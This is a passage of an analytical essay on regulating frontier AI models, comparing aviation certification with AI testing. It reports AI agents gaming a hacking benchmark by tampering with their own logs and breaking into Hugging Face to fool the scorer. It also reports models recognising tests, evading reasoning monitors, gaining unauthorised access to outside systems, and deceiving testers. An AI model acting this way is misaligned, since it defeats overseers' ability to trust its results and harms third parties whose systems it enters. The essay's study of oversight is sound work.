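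Concern was also growing inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that most recent outside assessments could not rule out a drastic acceleration within one to two years.

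Amodei still thought the people who proposed a pause in 2023 had been wrong at the time. He argued that the models of that year could not deceive or act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is a fair point about laboratory research, but a weaker one about institutions, because diplomats and engineers could have spent the next three years working out how to verify an agreement. The employees who signed the July statement said the world still lacked the tools to do this.

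Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Altman and Amodei later spoke about the danger at the UN Security Council. But agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a company to very little until someone sets a limit. Puel points out that Anthropic was the first laboratory to promise unilateral measures of this kind, and that they were modest.

The essay keeps the aviation model but adds a limit on the speed of AI development, which aviation rules lack, because Amodei now feared that safety work could not keep up with the models. Testing and auditing remained among his November principles, and embedded evaluators resemble inspectors in a factory. He still rejected a halt, and in November called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build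 AI safely.

### Permission to train, a cap or a treaty

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a 2018 Turing Award winner, wants control to begin earlier. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, he said developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". He also said no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. He wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, as they do in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

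Bengio therefore also uses aviation as a precedent. His proposal differs from Amodei's June plan mainly in timing and the burden of proof. The third party in Amodei's plan would assess a model that already existed. Bengio would require the company to make its case before training began, and the model would not be trained if the company could not do so.

His insurance requirement would also take effect earlier than an ordinary lawsuit, because an insurer has to estimate the danger in advance and might refuse to cover a model whose risks it could not estimate. In his November essay, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wanted companies to pay for harm when they failed to take reasonable care. That lets a company take the risk first and argue about fault afterwards. Insurance has its own weakness with catastrophes, since neither an insurer nor an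 AI company could pay for a pandemic.

Bengio thinks national licensing would not be enough. In an interview (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026), he compared AI to nuclear weapons as an international problem and called for "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". By 8 October he doubted that governments would regulate in time. In an open letter to AI researchers (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026), he urged those who put safety first to leave the leading companies, and wrote, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this is a stricter standard than any in aviation, where regulators let aircraft fly although some will crash. It would bar any system whose developer could not rule out a catastrophe.

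Others want new international bodies:

- More than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, proposed one on 13 October that would standardise how laboratories contain AI systems and keep a record of every failure. Companies would report each escape to it, and the reports would eventually become public. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release as well.
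- *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei's June essay on the Toda Peace Institute's website, recommends a global body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The UN General Assembly would start work on verification before the next major leap in capability. Countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting the standards.

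These bodies could exist alongside release tests. A halt would leave no new frontier models to test, because companies would stop making them. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign, according to its FAQ, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A cap would stop companies only from training models above some level. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

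A cap could use the same measure as the compute threshold in Anthropic's framework. Large companies that cross that threshold must accept tests and reports, but a cap would stop them from training the model at all. A cap would be easier for inspectors to apply than a safety test, because they would only have to measure computation. But it would forbid harmless models, and would have to fall as developers learned to get more ability from less computation.

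### The Hugging Face break-in

Unlike an aircraft that exists only as drawings, a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. It runs on computers during training and can affect other computers if its developer gives it the tools. Staff may then use it for months without selling it. In October 2025, Bengio (2025) and Charlotte Stix warned in *Time* of serious risks from this internal use. The events at OpenAI nine months later are the clearest example so far.

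OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems so hard that its creators suspected some had no solution. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found they could use a file-sharing system as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they then coordinated an attack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

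They did not need Hugging Face's help with the answers. Within hours of finding one another on the board, they had worked out how to produce an answer to any problem without solving it as intended. The remaining difficulty was the automated scorer, which might detect the cheating. The agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates:

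| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Activity leading up to the break-in begins |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

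A test before release could not have prevented this attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the market by late August and would have needed a test under Amodei's plan, but only the prototype's own testers could have stopped the prototype. The attack arose from an evaluation in which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

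Prompt incident reporting is the rule in Amodei's June essay that would have applied most clearly. Anthropic's framework would have given OpenAI 15 days from discovery, until 4 August, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on the second day. The rule would matter more for a company that preferred to keep quiet. The framework's six-monthly risk report might also have covered the prototype, but possibly long after the attack. The security rules were mainly meant to stop intruders, whereas the problem here was agents getting out.

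The November principles fit the case better. OpenAI would have had to complete a risk assessment before using a new frontier model internally, and the government could have blocked that use. Embedded evaluators might have noticed a warning sign that OpenAI found, a sharp rise in unintended communication between agents during training. But employees had the same access and missed the danger, so access alone would not have been enough. The speed limit would have made little difference, since the agents were taking a hacking test rather than designing a new model.

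Bengio's requirement would have applied before OpenAI trained the prototype, although it is hard to know whether experts would have foreseen this behaviour. The scientists' proposal addresses the failure most directly, because common containment standards could have required OpenAI to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI has since strengthened that safeguard.

The FAA also gets involved earlier than a regulator would under the June plan, because its staff inspect prototypes and supervise test flights. An AI regulator that copied this would oversee dangerous experiments as well as the finished product. The timing argument is therefore stronger against Amodei's June plan than against aviation regulation itself.

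Aviation also has an independent accident investigator. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The commenter suggested that the law should require this access after any sufficiently serious incident if the company would not grant it voluntarily. Under Amodei's reporting rule, the government would learn of an incident, but the rule alone would not let an outsider find out why it happened.

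The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In that respect it was the kind of accident regulators can learn from, and OpenAI has already improved its monitoring. Amodei worried that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he arrived at that timeframe. But the attack supports his more basic point that a company can lose control of its agents for days without knowing it.

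### Enforcement, lost benefits and evidence

A halt or a cap needs a way to catch cheats. Bengio gives a discouraging example from 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. AI may be harder to control in some ways, because a model's weights are far easier to copy than a stock of uranium. But training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which inspectors can physically count. China has called the American companies' appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

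The newsletter post *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, without waiting for a treaty, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. This would be much easier to enforce than a treaty, since the companies are under American law. But it could last only as long as the American lead, which Kimi K3 showed to be short, and a permanent cap would need China's agreement.

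Slowing or halting AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a two-year halt delayed such cures by two years, people who would have lived would die. This is a serious objection to a long halt, although the forecast is Amodei's own and the delay might be shorter, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. The objection is weaker against a short slowdown, because most of the benefits would still come, whereas a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would end them.

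Amodei's other reply was that legislators should not act before the evidence justifies it. In June he said that designing rules for nuclear-like AI would be as difficult as designing his present proposals would have been in 2024. His argument has some merit, because nobody has an agreed way to prove that a model is safe to train. A law demanding proof might therefore work as a ban until researchers found a way to provide it. Legislators could pass a ban openly if they wanted one, but otherwise they would have trouble saying what a company must show.

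But Amodei's own change of mind counts against waiting. Three months after warning against getting ahead of the danger, he decided that the whole industry had to slow down, and he had already said that Congress could take several years to act. Waiting for evidence works if the evidence arrives early enough to write a law, but for the worst risks, the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe. He partly allowed for this in June by asking governments to lay "the foundations to ramp up our response" as new dangers appeared. Work on containment standards and treaty verification would fit that description, and governments could begin it without first agreeing to a halt.

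## Whether an AI model can be tested like a car or an aircraft

Amodei's plan, like most of the stricter ones, assumes that a test can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

To certify a product, a regulator needs a specification of what the product must do, tests that give the same result when repeated, knowledge of the conditions in which people will use the product, and test results that correspond to harm in use. Brake testing meets all four requirements. The American standard requires a passenger car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. Any competent laboratory can repeat the measurement, engineers know what roads and drivers are like, and a car that needs more distance to stop will hit more people.

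### How frontier models measure up

In cybersecurity, the nearest thing to a specification is OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" ability. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This is clear enough to guide the company's own testers, but it is less objective than American car standards have to be, because two laboratories could disagree about how many systems are "many" and which ones count as "hardened".

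The threshold also describes something a model should not be able to do, which is harder to test than something a car should do. A car that stops in 60 metres has passed its test. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability, because the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions. Failure is therefore weak evidence of safety.

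Models do not behave identically every time, but evaluators can manage this by running a test repeatedly and reporting a success rate. A bigger problem is that tests become less reliable over time, because a model may have seen the answers during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that around 34% of the tasks in a collection METR draws on have public solutions. METR uses the collection to estimate a model's "time horizon", a measure for comparing models by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said that many people overstate its precision.

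Operating conditions are harder still to pin down. An aircraft is certified for a known range of speeds, heights and loads, and a trained pilot flies it. The same AI model may write a wedding speech and manage a company's servers. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. A model with a high benchmark score may not be good at finding and fixing real flaws. British officials therefore tried frontier models on the government's public code in weekly sessions.

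How closely test results track harm varies a good deal among the four areas that Amodei wants evaluators to cover.

### Cybersecurity

Evaluators have their best tests in this area. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. The institute's earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no intentionally planted route in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

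Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the Critical threshold.

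Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows what the underlying model can do, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets round the safeguards, but not that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. The setup error is harder to account for, because repeating the test twelve times cannot show how much harder it would have been with the correct setup.

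A regulator could reasonably treat this result as an alarm, but Zero Energy is already of little use as a pass mark for later models, since any model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra will get the maximum score. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the AI Security Institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute's previous corporate range, a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a person 20 hours, did not last long either. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then improved faster than that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

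Some tests are still too hard for models to complete. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. A rule that banned any model able to solve a "hard" challenge would be rather arbitrary.

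An approval for public release would also have to cover the model's safeguards. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its collection of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made twelve would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but it suggests that a high refusal rate may not stop a persistent attacker.

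### Biological weapons

Evaluators can't test a model by letting it help make a biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes such as uplift trials, which compare how well people do on relevant but harmless tasks with and without the model's help. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement.

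Such a trial can show that a model makes some steps easier. But the participants may be less skilled or determined than a real attacker, and the tasks leave out much of the work, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention. The trial could therefore make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. In a cybersecurity test, the model breaks into a network, which is much closer to the harm the regulator wants to prevent.

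Because the underlying knowledge is hard to remove from a model, safety depends heavily on the safeguards around it, which can lapse. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An evaluator who had tested those models with every classifier working would have approved a safer product than the one people were using.

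### Automated research

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. The tasks were not hard enough for METR to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests. By August, its models had largely mastered the best of them.

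METR then studied Anthropic as a company instead of a single model. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

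The range matters because Anthropic's estimate was close to a doubling. The company had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document called it "plausible" that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With METR's degree of uncertainty, an inspector who estimated a car's stopping distance at 70 metres could say only that it was between about 45 and 105 metres. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

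Outsiders cannot repeat the assessment either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. This was still an improvement on Anthropic's February risk report. METR had agreed with that report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, although METR's earlier research suggested that answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

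### Loss of control

To assess the risk of loss of control, evaluators need to know what a model would do given the chance, as well as what it can do. Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

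Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

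The agreement is thus less reassuring than it sounds. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason weakens with each stronger model, and a regulator that relied on it would need something to replace it before it stopped applying.

Nobody has an agreed replacement for car and aircraft tests that would work for AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of AI risk is too immature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She adds that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that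 an outsider could confirm or refute. An aircraft inspector would be in the same position if there were no agreed certification basis and the manufacturer had prepared only for the test flight.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested. An artificial task can contain clues, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of similar tests. The model may then behave more carefully than it would elsewhere, even without a plan to deceive anyone, because training may have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests without having the same effect in other situations.

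OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In March, METR (2026) had warned in a review of Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 that models recognising tests could weaken alignment assessments.

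Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured the exhaust on the road. Evaluators can likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, or make their tests more realistic. But Volkswagen wrote its software deliberately and investigators could look for the code, whereas an AI developer may not have intended its model to behave differently in tests. Road measurements also worked because the pollution did its damage gradually, while watching a model in use is a poor way to discover rare behaviour that could cause a catastrophe.

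A model that is confused about what is a test can also do harm outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

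Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth, which it discovered in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had to rely on an AI model to check what AI models had done because people could not have read so many records.

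### What changes after a test

A certified aircraft stays much the same from one flight to the next, and major changes to its design need the FAA's approval. An AI developer can alter a model by training it further, and a customer can extend what it does by connecting it to email, a bank account or another AI system.

According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version the AI Security Institute first tested. The later version was also the first model to solve an industrial control range called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain some of the difference between versions, which makes it harder to decide when a new version needs a new assessment.

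A developer may not intend such a change. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Engineers who fit new seats in an aircraft can usually say which systems the work affects and test only those. But further training can adjust weights throughout a model, so evaluators have less reason to assume that an old result still holds. This judgement can go wrong even in aviation, as it did with Boeing's redesign of MCAS.

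The FAA can assume that a qualified pilot will fly an aircraft, but people with widely varying skills and intentions use a public AI model. Once one of them finds a way around the model's safeguards, others can copy the method.

Repeating every test after every change would be slow, and a single test before release would soon be out of date. METR (2026) concluded from a pilot project that periodically assessing a whole company looks like a much more promising way to address misalignment than assessing one model at release. The pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over four weeks. The FAA does something similar in aviation, where it audits factories as well as designs. Company-wide assessments would also cover models that never go on sale, such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

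### Safety cases

If no fixed set of tests can establish that a model is safe, a developer can instead make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest one. British military aviation uses safety cases for its aircraft.

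Anthropic has been trying a version of this since October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the risk from its deployed models was very low but "not fully negligible". The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. A shortened version would run as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have kept hidden.
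2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe.
5. Anthropic has considered the important ways in which a catastrophe could happen.

Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with tests of the current ones. Suppose each kind of evidence would miss a severe problem one time in five. If they failed independently, both would miss it one time in 25. But if the earlier models also recognised their tests, both kinds of evidence could fail for the same reason, and together they might miss the problem nearly one time in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more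 often than it believes.

The claim about controls depends on staff keeping them in place. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the lapses in Anthropic's report, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. It is also impossible to prove that a company has considered every important danger. OpenAI's staff, for example, did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

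A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the document largely as paperwork. AI developers have a much shorter track record to make them complacent, but they have a stronger commercial reason to conclude that their models are safe.

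Even with these weaknesses, a safety case suits frontier models better than a pass mark. METR could accept Anthropic's overall conclusion about misalignment while explaining which parts of the argument did not support it. A regulator could use such criticism to demand better monitoring before the next model. But a safety case is less objective than a pass mark, because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is good enough. A company that lost the decision would have more to dispute in court than a carmaker whose brakes had failed a test.

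### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

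Tests can justify blocking a release even when they are too weak to prove that a model is safe. If testers catch a model deceiving them, they have found a real problem, even if they missed others. A law could block models that fail without treating every model that passes as safe. This would provide less assurance than an aircraft certificate, but it would still keep some dangerous models off the market.

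OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and it chose to withhold the model. It could have lowered the standard or released the model anyway. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests. This makes GPT-6.2 Astra's good results harder to trust than the bad results that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

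## Who would test the models, and what the law now requires

Amodei wants people outside an AI company to do at least part of the work that OpenAI did itself with GPT-6.1 Astra. Between April and June he mentioned an industry body, a government agency and licensed private evaluators as possible testers. The choice matters because even a good test is of little use if the tester depends on the company for money or cannot act on a bad result.

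### A body funded by the industry

Leading AI companies fund the Frontier Model Forum, Amodei's example in April. The Forum can call on people who build frontier models and know how they fail, expertise that is hard for an outsider to match. But its members decide what to share with it, it cannot stop any of them from releasing a model, and a member that found a standard too burdensome could leave. Even if the Forum only set the standards, as in Lapshin and Kotova's account, the tester would be applying standards that the companies had paid for.

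An industry body can have more power than this. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes two schemes that Western retailers set up after the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. American retailers wrote safety standards into their contracts with suppliers and had the factories inspected. European retailers went further by letting outside arbitrators enforce their scheme and putting trade unionists on its board, under a chair from the International Labour Organization.

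AI companies could sign a similar contract, promising to hold back any model that failed a test. But the retailers were inspecting their suppliers, whereas AI companies would be limiting their own releases.

How much pandemic risk to accept in return for faster medical research is a political judgement, and engineers have no special claim to make it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) call it a "democratic deficit" when governments leave such choices to industry.

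### A government agency

Taxpayers would fund an agency, and Congress could give it the power to reject a product, as the FAA can. The agency could also have a legal right to see models and records that a company would rather keep private.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that an agency would have the expertise. Governments have trouble hiring top engineers, and they think even good engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent new testing tools in government jobs. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. Britain's AI Security Institute is evidence against this view, since it built Zero Energy, though with help from a private security firm. The institute's weakness is that it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release.

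The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Anthropic was earning more than that every hour and a half in August. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

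The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes its crash-test data, which buyers can use even if the agency takes no action against the manufacturer.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right, but more money would do little for the public if the centre still published nothing.

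Political control could also hurt a developer that the administration disliked. Anthropic's framework would let the developer go to court, but an agency with $10 million a year could not afford many cases.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, first proposed licensed private evaluators in December 2019 and published a longer version of the proposal in a law journal in 2026. They did not devise the idea to suit Anthropic, which Clark co-founded later, although he already worked for another AI developer, OpenAI.

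A regulatory market works in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must hire one of them and pay its fees, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government audits the private regulators, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

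The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete by being lenient, because each keeps its licence only if it achieves the outcome the government sets. Clark and Hadfield hope the fees will attract investors and engineers to build testing tools that improve as quickly as AI does.

In an example about biological weapons, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer, including those with open-weight models, must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts grants the licences based on whether a company's testing "warrants high confidence" that skilled attackers could not get useful help from the model in making a biological weapon. The panel decides what counts as high confidence and adjusts its requirements as it learns more.

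The example also shows where the idea is weakest. A government can count self-driving car crashes to see which private regulator's clients have too many, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to make the same comparison. The panel would instead have to judge the quality of the testing, which would require much of the expertise that the government was hoping to get from the private sector.

Under Clark and Hadfield's plan, the government could authorise a private regulator to impose requirements on its clients and collect fines from them. Amodei would give private evaluators less power and leave enforcement to the government. Officials who answer to voters would decide whether to act, but an evaluator's warning would achieve nothing if they ignored it.

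The evaluator has a conflict of interest because its income comes from the company it evaluates. In their 2020 paper, Clark and Hadfield name capture and collusion as risks and discuss two failures. Boeing employed the people who checked its 737 MAX for the FAA. Credit rating agencies took fees from the issuers of mortgage securities and gave high ratings to many securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

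The paper presents the private bodies that certify medical devices as a more hopeful example. Their record is also mixed. A French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certification body approved its quality controls. The certifier's independence did not help because the company had hidden the silicone from the inspectors.

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators must face a realistic threat of losing their licences. They say a government needs enough regulators to replace one that fails, and may have to limit how many clients each can take. That would be difficult in frontier AI, where evaluators would have very few potential clients. If three evaluators shared the five to ten American developers, each would have about two or three clients, and losing one could cost it a third to a half of its income. An evaluator in that position would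 hesitate to publish a damning review.

Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random and sharing the funding, which would prevent a company from punishing its evaluator by leaving. But evaluators would then no longer compete for clients, and Clark and Hadfield expected better tools mainly because of that competition.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han later used game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators in a regulatory market. They warned against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would learn how closely their regulator was looking and behave just well enough to avoid detection, leaving the regulator to earn little from better tools. They recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that missed something they should have found. This again requires the government to be able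 to find out what the regulator missed.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's work. It proposes that private bodies do most of the work, including writing technical standards and auditing companies, and predicts that AI agents will let small teams accomplish much more. Those agents could ease the shortage of qualified evaluators, but they could also make evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate, if the best AI for checking a model came from the model's own developer.

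### The dismissals at OpenAI

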